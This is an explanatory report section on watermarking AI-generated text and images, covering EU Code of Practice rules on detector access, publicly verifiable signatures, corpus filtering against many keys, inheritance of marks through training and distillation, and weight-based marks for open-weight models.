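| Provider signs, anyone verifies | Everyone, on their own computers | Everyone | Everyone, including the accused | Nothing that helps a forger, but anyone can see when the mark is gone |

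### What the rules require and what providers offer

Measure 2.1 of the Code of Practice makes public access the default. If the general public may see a provider's AI-generated content, the provider must let them check it free of charge. The provider can do this by publishing a specification, supplying software or running an online service.

Text is an exception because its marks are less reliable, so a provider may limit the text detector to verified expert users with a legitimate need. The Code lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers (bodies that report illegal content to platforms), independent researchers, educational and research organisations, and civil society groups. The provider must lift the restriction when more reliable text detectors become the state of the art.

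The large providers all use this exception or offer less. Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview to roughly the organisations on that list, and to some businesses that have to check marks on their own Claude output. OpenAI began taking applications in October 2026. Access starts with researchers, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The company decides case by case, and the tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

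Google offers outsiders no detector for text from the models it hosts, according to a reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Google's detector portal accepts only images, video and audio, and its open-source text detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. A text version of a cloud service is in development but has no release date. An earlier reply in the thread said that text from the Gemini API had no watermark, and the person who wrote it later corrected this. The customers who had asked couldn't check for themselves because they had no detector.

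Access to image detectors is much wider. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public checker, which has covered images since May 2026 and audio since July, and an interface that developers can build into their own software. The checker recognises only OpenAI's content, though the company marks its images with Google's SynthID technique.

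In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

None of these arrangements serves a developer who wants to filter a training corpus. Commercial developers are not on Anthropic's list or in the Code's examples. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a developer could argue that it has a legitimate need, but providers don't have to agree. A university group building an open training set has a better claim, because the Code provides for free access for research institutions with no limit on requests. But the Code also encourages providers to use rate limits against attacks, and it has no provision for which rule takes precedence when a researcher submits ten billion documents.

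The rule on fees may also work against filtering. Only providers with fewer than a million monthly users are allowed to charge heavy users of the detector. A large provider would therefore seem to have to pay for a rival's corpus scan, which gives it a good reason to refuse the rival access. Paid bulk access would probably serve developers better, because large providers would have less reason to refuse it.

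For now, a provider can filter out its own text and hardly anyone else's. Suppose 10% of a corpus is human and the rest is AI-generated, a fifth of it by the provider's own model. By Kanabar and Gastpar's formula, the filter with 10% false positives would multiply the effective amount of human text by only 1.1, compared with 4.5 if it could detect all the AI text.

### Contesting a finding

Vetted access creates a fairness problem. A university can apply for a detector as an educational organisation, but a student it accuses of cheating cannot. The student has to trust the university's report of the result or find a researcher with access who will repeat the test.

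The Code lets whoever runs a test download a signed result with a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the text. Since changing one character changes the hash, the student can prove it if the university tested a different version of the essay. But the signed result doesn't have to include the score, the threshold or the false positive rate, so it may not show how strong the evidence is. An institution that relies on a finding should have to disclose all three.

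Another difficulty is that the provider has an interest in the result. Zhao and colleagues point out that a watermark can help show whether a model produced harmful content that people attribute to it. But if only the provider holds the key, nobody outside can check its calculation when it finds no mark in a text that has embarrassed it. A court could appoint an expert to run the test under confidentiality, or the provider could leave a copy of the key with an independent body in advance. The Code requires something close to this only when a provider stops offering its detector without a replacement, for instance because it goes out of business. The provider must then hand the detector over to the authorities.

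People who submit a text to the detector reveal it to the provider. This can deter a reporter with a leaked document, or a developer with a corpus that took years to assemble, from using the detector at all. Under the Code, providers must delete submitted texts immediately and may use them only for detection, with narrow exceptions such as security. Providers can reduce the exposure further by accepting a transformed version that hides the text's meaning. For example, a statistical detector could work from hashes of short runs of tokens, although common phrases would still be easy to guess.

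### Marks that anyone can verify

A publicly detectable watermark replaces the single secret key with a pair. The provider keeps a private key, which makes digital signatures, and publishes a public key, which can only check them. C2PA metadata uses the same kind of signature, but here the signature goes into the words. One design works like this:

1. The model writes an opening passage, say 100 tokens, in the usual way.
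2. The software hashes the passage and signs the hash with the private key. A compact signature is about 400 bits long.
3. A public hash function gives every short block of words the value 0 or 1. For each bit of the signature, the model writes a block and tries again if it has the wrong value. On average this takes two tries.
4. A reader hashes the opening passage, reads the bits from the blocks that follow, and checks the signature with the public key.

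Unmarked text practically never triggers the detector, because it would have to contain a valid signature by accident. Nobody without the private key can sign a new opening passage, so publishing the detector doesn't help forgers. An accused person can run the same check as the accuser and get the same answer. A valid signature is therefore far better proof that a provider's model wrote a passage than a score from a private detector.

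Embedding a signature requires a long passage and makes the watermark less robust. If each bit takes a block of four tokens, the signature fills 1,600 tokens and the whole passage is 1,700 tokens, or almost 1,300 English words, which is longer than most posts and emails. Code and other predictable text would need longer blocks, because the model must have a real choice between a block that means 0 and one that means 1.

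The signature also breaks easily. If an editor replaces 1% of the tokens at scattered points, about 4% of the blocks change, and half of those switch to the wrong value. That leaves about eight wrong bits in 400, and a single wrong bit invalidates the signature, so fewer than 1 in 5,000 such texts would still pass the check. Error-correcting codes can repair wrong bits but require a longer text, and they don't help with the opening passage, which has to match exactly. Only 37% of 100-token openings are still intact after 1% of tokens change, and almost none are after 10%. By contrast, the earlier calculation implies that a filter would still find 95% of 1,500-token texts carrying an ordinary statistical mark after a 10% edit.

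A valid signature covers only the opening passage of an article. Someone can add a harmful paragraph after that passage, and the signature will still be valid. The person who presents the article as evidence therefore has to show which words the signature covers.

Anyone could use a public signature to filter training data without asking permission. It would catch long pages that people had copied exactly, with no false positives, but would miss most text that people had edited even slightly. For attribution, it would give excellent evidence against careless people but none against anyone who changed a few words. A public signature is better suited to a provider that wants to vouch for its text, such as a company publishing official answers, than to filtering or attribution.

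### Scanning a corpus against many keys

Even a developer with perfect access would have to deal with many separate marks. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from another company's model, because that company has a different key and perhaps a different method. About 190 organisations signed the EU code in July 2026, though not all of them necessarily run their own marks. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies serving the same open model, each with its own key, so that anyone checking one post would have to use a hundred detectors.

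The computing needed to run the detector is the easy part. If one processor core can score a million tokens a second, checking a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, about the size of the Mellum2 corpus, would take about 2,800 core-hours for one key. A hundred keys would take 280,000 core-hours, which would cost $14,000 at five cents per core-hour. The true figure could easily be ten times higher, since the assumed speed is a guess and each tokenizer needs its own pass over the text, but it would still be small compared with the cost of training a large model on the corpus.

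Sending the text to the providers is much harder. At 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus has 10 billion documents and takes up about 40 terabytes. A detector that handled 1,000 documents a second would take 116 days to check them all. The developer would also have to send a full copy to each of a hundred companies, many of them competitors. A provider could instead install its detector in the developer's data centre, on hardware that hides the key. The Code allows providers to supply detectors as software, but software on an ordinary machine would not keep the key safe for long.

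Sampling avoids most of this if the developer is willing to judge websites instead of single documents. Testing 1,000 pages from each of 10,000 large sites takes 10 million queries, which the same detector could answer in less than three hours. The developer can use the share of pages flagged to estimate how much of each site is marked, to within about four percentage points, and give heavily marked sites less weight. Sampling misses the differences within a site, but a provider could allow it without handing over a key or scanning anyone's whole corpus.

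False positives are a bigger obstacle than computing. If a developer tested every document with a hundred keys and accepted a 10% false positive rate for each, it would flag almost all human writing. To keep the total rate at 10%, it can allow only about 0.1% per key. With the mark from the Gemma test, this lowers the detection rate for 400-token passages from 90% to about 30%, and the gain at 10% human text from 4.5 to 1.2. The detection rate for 1,500-token documents is still about 97%.

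If five companies produce nearly all the AI text on the web, the developer can test for those five at 2% each and ignore the others. It would then find about 69% of their marked 400-token passages, for a gain of about 2.2.

### One mark for many models

Using the same watermarking method, or even the same key, would not be enough to make providers' marks compatible, because most text marks depend on tokens and each model family divides text into tokens differently (Wang and Li 2026, *ByteMark*). The word "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5, two for GPT-Neo and three for TinyLlama. When Wang and Li tested SynthID-Text at a 1% false positive rate, they detected every marked text with the right tokenizer but only 0.6% with the wrong one, which is no better than chance. Trying six tokenizers raised the false positive rate from 1% to 5.8%, almost exactly what six independent tests would give.

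ByteMark bases its watermark on bytes, the numbers computers use to store text, rather than on tokens. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. The key and the last eight bytes determine a score between 0 and 1 for each possible next byte. The software averages these scores over the bytes in each candidate token and adds a constant to the logits of the quarter of candidates with the highest averages. The model then samples as usual, at 97% of its normal speed.

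The detector needs only the text and the key. It recomputes the score of every byte, counts each repeated combination once, and compares the average with the 0.5 expected in unmarked text. For m distinct scores,

z = √(12m) × (average − 0.5)

An average of 0.568 over 417 scores gives z = 4.8, which was the typical result for 50 marked texts of about 430 bytes each. The highest z among 50 human texts was 2.4. Wang and Li detected 99.5% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate across three small models with different tokenizers. False positives on human text also stayed close to the predicted rate in Chinese and German, which matters because a filter must not strip out particular languages.

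The test conditions were easy. The models had between 1.4 and 3 billion parameters, and the mark slightly distorts their probabilities. SynthID-Text found everything in this test but only 39% of 200-token passages in the test on Gemma. ByteMark would probably also do worse on the models people use now. Wang and Li outline a version closer to SynthID-Text but have not tested it.

If providers shared a common mark, a developer filtering training data would run one test with one threshold, so false positives would not add up across providers. The mark would also survive paraphrasing by a participating model, because that model would add it again. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the detector scored 0.99 after a participating model rewrote the texts and 0.83 after the same model rewrote them without adding the mark.

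The same change would make attribution harder for an investigator. If all the providers use one key, a match shows that some participating model produced the text, but not which company's, so the investigator can't take even the first step of identifying the provider. The key is also harder to protect because every provider has to hold it, and Wang and Li warn that a single leak would expose all of them. Wang and Li's detector can run in a web browser, but only if the person using it has the key.

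### Shared access by February 2027

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code of Practice, signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard interface that passes each query to the right detectors, run a shared detector through a consortium that any signatory can join, or put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. They can also use another method that works equally well.

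With a standard interface, a newspaper would not have to visit a hundred websites, but each provider would still decide whom to answer and how often. A consortium could do more for filtering because its members could trade access to their detectors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have reason to find one another's text in their training data. A small developer with no marked output has less to offer in return, so its access would depend on the consortium's rules for outsiders. If the members keep their own keys and the consortium only combines the answers, a break-in at one company would not necessarily expose the other companies' keys.

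Signposts could affect developers most. The Code presents them as a way to choose a detector, but finding one in a text is also evidence that the text is AI-generated. A developer could look for signposts on its own computers without asking any provider, and send only doubtful cases to a private detector. A signpost needs only 8 bits to distinguish 190 signatories, and the PURA scheme recovered a 36-bit message from most 200-token texts.

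Text has limited room for both marks, however. A signpost strong enough to survive editing uses some of the same word choices as the private mark, and the Code forbids signposts that make other marks less robust. A signpost will also be easier to remove, and probably to imitate, because anyone can read it. A publisher could add one to its own human-written articles to keep developers from training on them. Developers would then lose some good text, but nobody should accuse a provider based on a signpost alone.

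## Testing whether models trained on marked content inherit the mark

Some marked text gets past every filter, and a model trained on it can begin to produce the mark. This inheritance is called radioactivity in research papers. It matters for both filtering and attribution, because if company B trains a model on company A's marked text, an investigator may trace that model's output to company A.

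### How a model picks up a mark

Suppose people follow "the report" with "shows" and "suggests" equally often, and company A's key favours "shows" in that position. With the green-list mark described earlier (δ = 2), A's model writes "shows" 88% of the time. If 5% of the examples of this context in company B's training data come from A's model, about 52% of them use "shows". B's model then learns to prefer "shows" slightly, without anyone intending it, as they would in a forgery.

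Watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities can also pass to B. They preserve those probabilities only on average over all possible keys, but B's training data contain text made with one particular key. Under that key, the same context always pushes the choice of the next token in the same direction.

The green lists for different contexts are unrelated, so the model learns a separate preference for each context. It can reproduce the mark only where it has seen marked text after the same preceding tokens. Elsewhere, it picks green tokens no more often than chance, so an inherited mark is much weaker than the original.

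### The test, step by step

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that text watermarks pass from one language model to another. They found the ordinary detector too weak on the second model's output, so they designed a test that concentrates on the contexts where an inherited preference should appear. If the tester has B's model weights, it works like this:

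1. Take marked text from A's model, preferably of the kind that B may have trained on.
2. Feed it to B's model. At each position, record the token that B's model considers most likely to come next.
3. Use A's key to check whether that predicted token is on the green list for the preceding tokens.
4. Skip any context that has already occurred in the same text, because B's model could simply copy the green token that followed it there. Across texts, count each pair of context and prediction only once, since a repeat always gets the same score.
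5. Count the green predictions and compute a p-value, the probability that a model with no exposure to the mark would score at least this high. For such a model, the count follows a binomial distribution with the usual green share γ.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and the tester scores a million predictions. About 250,000 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 433. If B's model predicts 253,000 green tokens, the result is 6.9 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 2 in a trillion. The same preference would add about one green token to a 400-token text, which no detector could notice.

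If B offers its model only through an interface, the tester has to generate new text with the model and score that instead. The tester reduces noise by counting only contexts that also occur in A's marked text.

Sander and colleagues used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned Llama-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights, they detected the inherited mark at a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training text was marked. The fine-tuned models' average benchmark scores stayed between 15.5 and 15.9 regardless of how much of the text was marked, so a developer would probably not notice the mark from the model's performance.

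The tester doesn't need to know exactly which texts B used, although knowing helps. At the 5% share, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when only one in 1,000 of the texts fed to B had been in its training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when one in ten had been.

### How the test can accuse an innocent model

A test on a million tokens also magnifies small errors. Fernandez and colleagues warn that a particular key may favour common phrases, which could raise the expected share of green tokens from 0.5 to 0.505. This adds only 0.2 standard deviations to the score of a 400-token text, but it adds 10 over a million tokens, enough to flag any model that was never trained on watermarked text.

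They therefore tried 50 candidate keys for each setup on 100 unmarked texts and kept the key whose p-values were closest to what chance would produce. They also checked false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, but the documents averaged only 715 tokens. A provider that plans to test whole models should check its key on millions of tokens at a time, and on models whose training ended before the key existed.

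Some watermarks invalidate the test by producing false positives. Fernandez and colleagues watermarked documents by rephrasing them, and a document's owner can also use these marks to test whether somebody has trained on it. One method they tried, WaterMax, generates several unmarked versions of each passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens. This tends to select passages in which the natural next word is green, and any model that writes in a similar way will predict those words too. On a model that had never trained on the marked text, the test gave a p-value of one in a million for WaterMax. For ordinary green-list text it gave 0.93, which correctly gives no evidence of training.

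### Students trained on a teacher's answers

The clearest results for text come from distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". In *TextSeal*, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the student was Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers fine-tuned the student with LoRA on 1,991 to 2,408 worked solutions to maths problems, all marked.

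All three marks passed to the student models. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID, 10⁻²⁵ for Aaronson's method and 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal. A separate comparison of scoring rules in the same paper gives 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal. The gap is hard to explain but doesn't change the conclusion. When the researchers gave each student the same amount of data, Aaronson's method left the strongest trace. The test conditions were ideal because the researchers had each student's weights and fed it the same solutions it had trained on.

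An outside company usually has only the suspect model's answers. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for that case, which compares the real key with 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used for its customers. The provider's model answers a set of questions under each key. For each set of answers, and for about a million tokens from the suspect, the researchers calculate how a small reference model would have to change to become more likely to write that text. They remove the changes that ordinary models have in common and rank the keys by how closely their remaining changes match the suspect's. If the real key ranks first out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

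Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 kinds, each on about 1,900 marked maths solutions. At a 0.1% false positive rate, their test identified 79% of the students when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The version of Sander and colleagues' test that uses only a model's output identified 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students that the new test missed had failed to learn the maths. The older test did much better on one of these kinds, Gemma-2-2B, so it makes sense to run both.

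The new test needs a heavily marked training set. With a three-token window, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the solutions carried the mark, but detected over 90% of student models at a 1% false positive rate once the share reached 75%. Detection also depended on the size of the LoRA add-on used in training, with the test detecting 16% of students at rank 16 and all of them at rank 512.

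### Images

Kerner and colleagues fully fine-tuned several image generators on 1,000 images carrying BitMark, their watermark for the Infinity model, and then checked individual images from the fine-tuned models for the mark. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found it in 99.7% of images from a second copy of Infinity and 98.9% from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works very differently from Infinity. It found the mark in only about 25% of images from VAR models and about 4% from RAR models.

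Models probably inherit BitMark so well because it repeats the same pattern throughout an image. Infinity builds an image from bits, and BitMark always favours the pairs 01 and 10 over 00 and 11, whereas the tokens a text mark favours change with the context. An Infinity image also has more than 300,000 bits in which the pattern can accumulate, compared with a few hundred tokens in a typical web post.

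Other image marks disappeared in training. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested marks for latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed version of an image and then expand it. Stable Signature, PRC and Tree-Ring were detectable in every original image. After a second latent diffusion model was fully fine-tuned on those images, 1% of its outputs tested as marked, which matches the false positive rate. Even 800 rounds of training on a single marked image didn't transfer the mark.

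Meintz and colleagues trace the loss to training, in which the model repeatedly adds noise to the compressed images and learns to remove it. Tree-Ring did pass to a model that works directly on pixels, and the detector found it in 80% of that model's images. Their own mark, WIAR, appeared in 29 to 38% of images from models of the same kind but did not pass to other kinds.

BitMark shows that a latent diffusion model can inherit a mark from its training images if the mark is robust enough. Kerner and colleagues link this inheritance to the mark's survival under CtrlRegen, an attack that adds and removes noise much as training does and that erases Tree-Ring and Stable Signature. At least for images, then, making a mark harder to remove may also make it easier to inherit. This is a problem for attribution, which needs a robust mark but becomes less reliable when other models inherit it.

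| Experiment | Second model and training | Marked share | Content needed for one test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues, green list | Llama-7B, fine-tuned on instructions | 5% | Up to millions of tokens, with the weights | p below 10⁻⁵ |
| *TextSeal*, SynthID mark | Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | 100% | 1.4–2.2 million tokens, with the weights | p about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Chang and colleagues, three-token window | 24 kinds of model, LoRA | 100% | About a million tokens of output | 45% of models at 0.1% false positives |
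| Kerner and colleagues, BitMark | Infinity-2B, full fine-tuning | 100% | One image | 99.7% of images at 1% false positives |
| Meintz and colleagues, WIAR | Same kind of model, fine-tuning | 100% | One image | 29–38% of images at 1% false positives |
| Meintz and colleagues, latent diffusion marks | Stable Diffusion 2.1, full fine-tuning | 100% | One image | 1% of images at 1% false positives, no better than chance |

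### One document or a million tokens

The text experiments show that a model as a whole has inherited a mark, but an investigator usually has a single document. A rough calculation suggests that the ordinary detector, set to a 1% false positive rate, would flag about 2% of the student model's 400-token documents. The strongest result in *TextSeal*, a p-value of 10⁻¹¹⁰, corresponds to about 22 standard deviations over roughly two million tokens. Because this figure grows with the square root of the number of tokens, it would be only about 0.3 standard deviations for 400 tokens.

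At the investigator's threshold of one in a million, the rate would rise to about 4 or 5 in a million. It would be higher for longer documents, around 90 in a million at 4,000 tokens. These figures probably overstate the rate in normal use, because they come from a test on the student's own training text.

An inherited watermark is unlikely to make an investigator blame the wrong company for a single email or post. But a popular model writes so many documents that a search through all of them would find some false matches.

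Pretraining could produce different results. These text experiments fine-tuned models on fairly small datasets, whereas marked text that gets past a filter usually ends up in a web-scale corpus. Even 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, so a model would see common contexts in marked text many times. But it would see them far more often in unmarked text, and later training could weaken what it learned from the marked text.

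### When the filter's misses mislead an investigator

Suppose 20% of company B's corpus carries A's mark and the rest is human. With the detection rates from the Gemma test, a filter that accepts 1% false positives leaves a corpus that is still 9% marked, while one that accepts 10% leaves just under 3%. Sander and colleagues detected inheritance when 5% of the training data was marked and they had the model's weights. Accepting more false positives would therefore help protect A from blame for B's output, as well as improve B's data.

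A lenient filter can also cause the test to miss inheritance. It deletes the human documents that happen to match A's key best, so the remaining human text has slightly fewer green tokens than chance. By the same bell-curve approximation, this shortfall would cancel the average effect of a marked share of about 7%. A developer who filters with A's key and then finds no inherited preference may still have let some marked text through.

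Filtering still works if the mark points to the wrong company. If a third developer's filter flags B's output as A's, it is still right to remove the text, because a model wrote it. Kerner and colleagues wanted BitMark to be inherited for this reason. A company could then filter out both its own output and images from models trained on that output.

For attribution, the same flag is an error. If B's image generator produces a fake photograph of a clinic that carries BitMark, an investigator could easily conclude that A's generator made it. At the rates for a second copy of Infinity, this would happen almost every time with a 1% false positive rate. A stricter threshold wouldn't reliably prevent it, because the image does contain the mark.

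With text, the danger grows when an investigator pools many documents. Suppose a propaganda campaign has 1,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. If A's model wrote them all with the mark from the Gemma test, the pooled score would be nearly 130 standard deviations above chance. A score of 5 would still have a tiny p-value, but it would be far too low for a million tokens of A's output. It could mean that another model inherited the mark, or that A's model wrote about 4% of the articles.

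The investigator can tell direct use of A's model from inheritance by looking at how the score is distributed across the articles. A few high scores suggest direct use, while a slight excess in every article suggests inheritance. Checking for B's own mark also helps, because it should be much stronger in B's output than any inherited mark.

### Detecting unauthorised distillation

Some providers want later models to inherit their marks, because an inherited mark is evidence that somebody trained on their output. Competitors can query a model thousands of times and train a cheaper one on its answers, often against the provider's terms. According to Chang and colleagues, providers have responded by hiding their models' reasoning, but competitors can still recover or reconstruct much of it. A provider can test for an inherited mark without having kept a copy of every answer, which it would need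 to test whether a model has seen particular texts.

A positive result shows that the model's training data depended on marked text, but not how the developer got it. B may have scraped web pages that A's customers published, or hired writers who secretly used A's chatbot to produce examples, a possibility that Sander and colleagues mention. B may also have trained on the output of a third model that had inherited the mark. Meintz and colleagues saw a mark pass from one model to the next in small pixel-based image models. The detector found the mark in 82.5% of images from a model trained on marked pictures, and in 82.2% of images from a second model trained on the first one's output.

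The subject of the suspected training data therefore matters. Chang and colleagues tested student models that had learned maths from a marked teacher and, with a three-token window and a 1% false positive rate, detected 83% of them on similar maths problems. The rate fell to 10% on simple school problems and to 1% in general chat. A strong result on the skill that A sells is better evidence of distillation than a weak result across all subjects, which looks more like web contamination.

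A developer can also train a student model by having another model grade its answers, without copying the other model's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark in the grades alone can pass to the student and appear in the form of its answers and the way it solves problems. A filter that searches for marked text would find nothing to remove in such data.

### What a designer can adjust

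The number of preceding tokens that the mark depends on, called its window, has the clearest effect on whether a student model inherits the mark. With a longer window, each context recurs less often in the training data, so the student learns less about it. In Chang and colleagues' main test, lengthening the window from one token to three cut the detection rate from 79% to 45%. But a longer window also makes the mark easier to damage by editing.

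Changing the key regularly would help attribution more directly. A model can inherit only keys that A used before the model's training data were collected, so a match with this month's key on a newly written text would almost certainly not be inherited. But the filter would have to try every key that A might have used for a document, which would add false positives unless the document has a reliable date. A distillation test would also have less text for each key.

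Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens, is a poor way to prevent inheritance because it weakens the original mark as well as the inherited one, making both harder to detect. For images, the designer can choose between a mark that later models readily inherit, such as BitMark, and one that latent diffusion training erases, such as Tree-Ring.

A provider can reasonably use one text watermark both to catch distillation and to attribute single texts, as long as the signal that student models inherit is too faint to flag single documents. The provider should test this by training a student on marked output from its own model and running the ordinary detector on the student's documents. The two aims conflict for an image watermark that models inherit as readily as BitMark, so the provider needs other evidence to identify the generator that made a picture.

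### Checking a new model before release

A developer who wants to know whether a new model has inherited other companies' marks needs those companies' help, because the test requires their keys. Handing an unreleased model to a competitor is risky, so a neutral auditor could hold both the model and the keys, or the other company could run its test on protected hardware at the developer's site. If neither is possible, the developer can send the other company a large sample of the model's output, but that test is much weaker.

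The developer should test the finished model on each subject it was trained on, with several system prompts, and test the weights wherever possible. Chang and colleagues further trained marked student models on unmarked reasoning text, and their output-only test then did no better than chance at a 1% false positive rate. A test with access to the weights still detected 82% of the students when the mark used a one-token window. *Watershed*, a benchmark for methods of tracing training data, also found that a method's effectiveness varies from one stage to another, so passing one kind of test isn't enough.

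If the developer tests for a hundred marks at a 0.1% false positive rate each, a clean model has almost a 10% chance of failing at least one test. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for each key lowers this chance to 0.1%, but a method that ranks the real key against decoys would then need 99,999 decoys. It takes less work to screen each key against 999 decoys, then use new prompts and new decoys to retest any key that ranks first.

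The developer should also run the ordinary detectors on several thousand normal outputs of the length users usually request. If a detector flags them no more often than unmarked human text, inheritance is probably too weak to cause many false attributions. If it flags them more often, the developer can look for the source of the marked data and retrain without it, or at least publish the measured rate so investigators can account for it.

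Further training on unmarked text might also make the inherited mark fade from the model's output. A company that had copied a competitor's model would do the same to hide the copying, so an honest developer should keep the earlier version of the model and a record of where its training data came from.

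## Marking the output of open-weight models

Most text watermarks depend on the software that samples each token. A provider that runs its own model controls that software, but once a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model with their own software and leave out the watermark. The first public code for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, added a watermark in a separate step after generating each image, and users could disable it by deleting one line of code.

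Many users run downloaded models with programs written by somebody else. If the program has no marking step, the text has no mark, even if the user deleted nothing. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that the mark has to be in the weights, so that ordinary sampling produces it. A company that hosts an open model for customers can still add a mark during sampling, because it controls the software.

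### Training the model to produce the mark

A developer can do on purpose what happens by accident when a model inherits a mark from its training data:

1. The developer applies a watermark, such as a green list, to its own model, the teacher.
2. It trains a copy, the student, either on text that the teacher writes or to match the teacher's marked probabilities for every possible next token.
3. It releases the student and keeps the key. The ordinary green-list detector then works on the student's text.

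The student model learns the watermark only partly. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to imitate a green-list watermark with δ = 1. The detector scored 0.99 on the teacher's text and 0.84 on the student's, where 0.5 is guessing. When the green list depended on the previous two tokens, the detector scored only 0.54 on the student's text, even with a stronger watermark (δ = 2).

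OpenMark adapts the watermark pattern to the student model. A small network reads the previous ten words and gives every token in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. The software adds these scores to the teacher's logits, and the student learns to match the result. The same training also adjusts the network towards scores that the student can reproduce more easily. A penalty keeps the network from setting every score to zero, which would be the easiest pattern to learn.

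The detector averages the network's scores for the tokens in a text. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 92% of marked 200-token texts from Llama 3 8B, compared with 83% for a student that imitated a fixed green list. OpenMark's text had a perplexity of 4.2, compared with 4.9 for the student's and 3.6 for the unmarked model's.

### Changing the weights directly

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) skips the training and adds a small random number to each weight in part of one layer. The numbers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and together form the key, ξ.

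To test a text, the detector runs it through the original model and calculates a gradient, g, which lists how much a small increase in each of those weights would raise the text's probability. The added noise made some texts more likely than before, so the gradients of marked texts tend to point in the same direction as the noise. The detector measures this agreement with

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. With only two weights, a gradient of (3, 4), noise of (1, 2) and σ = 1, the result is (3 + 8) / 5 = 2.2.

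If a text is independent of the key, ψ follows the standard normal distribution exactly, no matter who wrote the text or how repetitive it is. A threshold of 4.75 therefore gives a false positive rate of one in a million, without the assumption of independent tokens that weakens green-list tests. This guarantee is valuable for attribution, but it is an average over all the keys the developer might have drawn. If many human texts have similar gradients, one unlucky key could flag a lot of them, so the developer should still check its key on human text.

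The basic method's signal is weak unless the noise is strong enough to harm the writing. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with weak noise and then trains the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding text with a high ψ while keeping it close to good human writing. On 200-token news passages from Llama 2 7B, this raised detection from 71% to 98% at a 1% false positive rate. SynthID-Text, applied during sampling, reached 99% in the same test.

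Those rates would probably be lower for the models people chat with, as SynthID-Text's much weaker result in the Gemma test suggests. Most tests of weight marks use base models, which continue a text and have more choice at each word.

OpenStamp, described by Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, changes only the model's final layer. This layer is a matrix that turns the hidden state, a list of numbers representing the text so far, into one logit per token. OpenStamp adds a second matrix to it, which combines three operations:

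1. A projection moves hidden states with similar meanings closer together, so that a paraphrase tends to receive the same mark.
2. A selector uses the projected state to choose among 254 fixed green lists, often blending several.
3. A list matrix raises the logits of the tokens on the chosen lists.

All three are matrix multiplications, so the developer can multiply the three matrices together once and add the result to the final layer. Any program that runs the model then applies the mark without a separate step.

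The detector compares each token's probability with and without the added matrix. If the mark raised a token's probability from 20% to 30%, the token contributes log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. A fall from 20% to 15% contributes −0.29. The detector averages these values over the text. Bakshi and colleagues report that it found at least 99% of marked 200-token passages at a 1% false positive rate. On Python code, where sampling-time marks did badly in the Gemma test, it found 92% of passages from Llama 2 7B and 84% from Mistral 7B at a 0.1% false positive rate. These were again base models, but using the actual probabilities also helps a detector with predictable text.

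OpenStamp lacks GaussMark's guarantee against false positives. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) shows that text from the original, unmarked model is 100 times likelier under the marked model than under the original at most 1% of the time. But that limit doesn't cover text from other models or from human writers, for whom an investigator most needs protection against false positives. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the typical score of unmarked text depends on its source, so the detector can't give a valid p-value.

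The original final layer also has to stay private, because anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover the mark. The same subtraction would reveal a GaussMark key. These methods therefore suit only new releases. Bakshi and colleagues published marked versions of four popular open models, but people who want unmarked text can download the originals.

### What survives when users change the model

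Users of open models routinely compress them, merge them with other models or train them further. Gloaguen and colleagues tested several watermarks on Llama 2 7B after such changes. The table gives the share of watermarked 200-token passages that the detector found at a 5% false positive rate. With 100 passages per test, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Change to the model | Imitated green list | GaussMark |
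|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half of the weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps on web text, LoRA | 76% | 86% |
| 500 steps on web text, all weights | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps on web text, all weights | 22% | 29% |
| 2,500 steps on maths, LoRA | 99% | 96% |
| 2,500 steps on maths, all weights | 55% | 66% |

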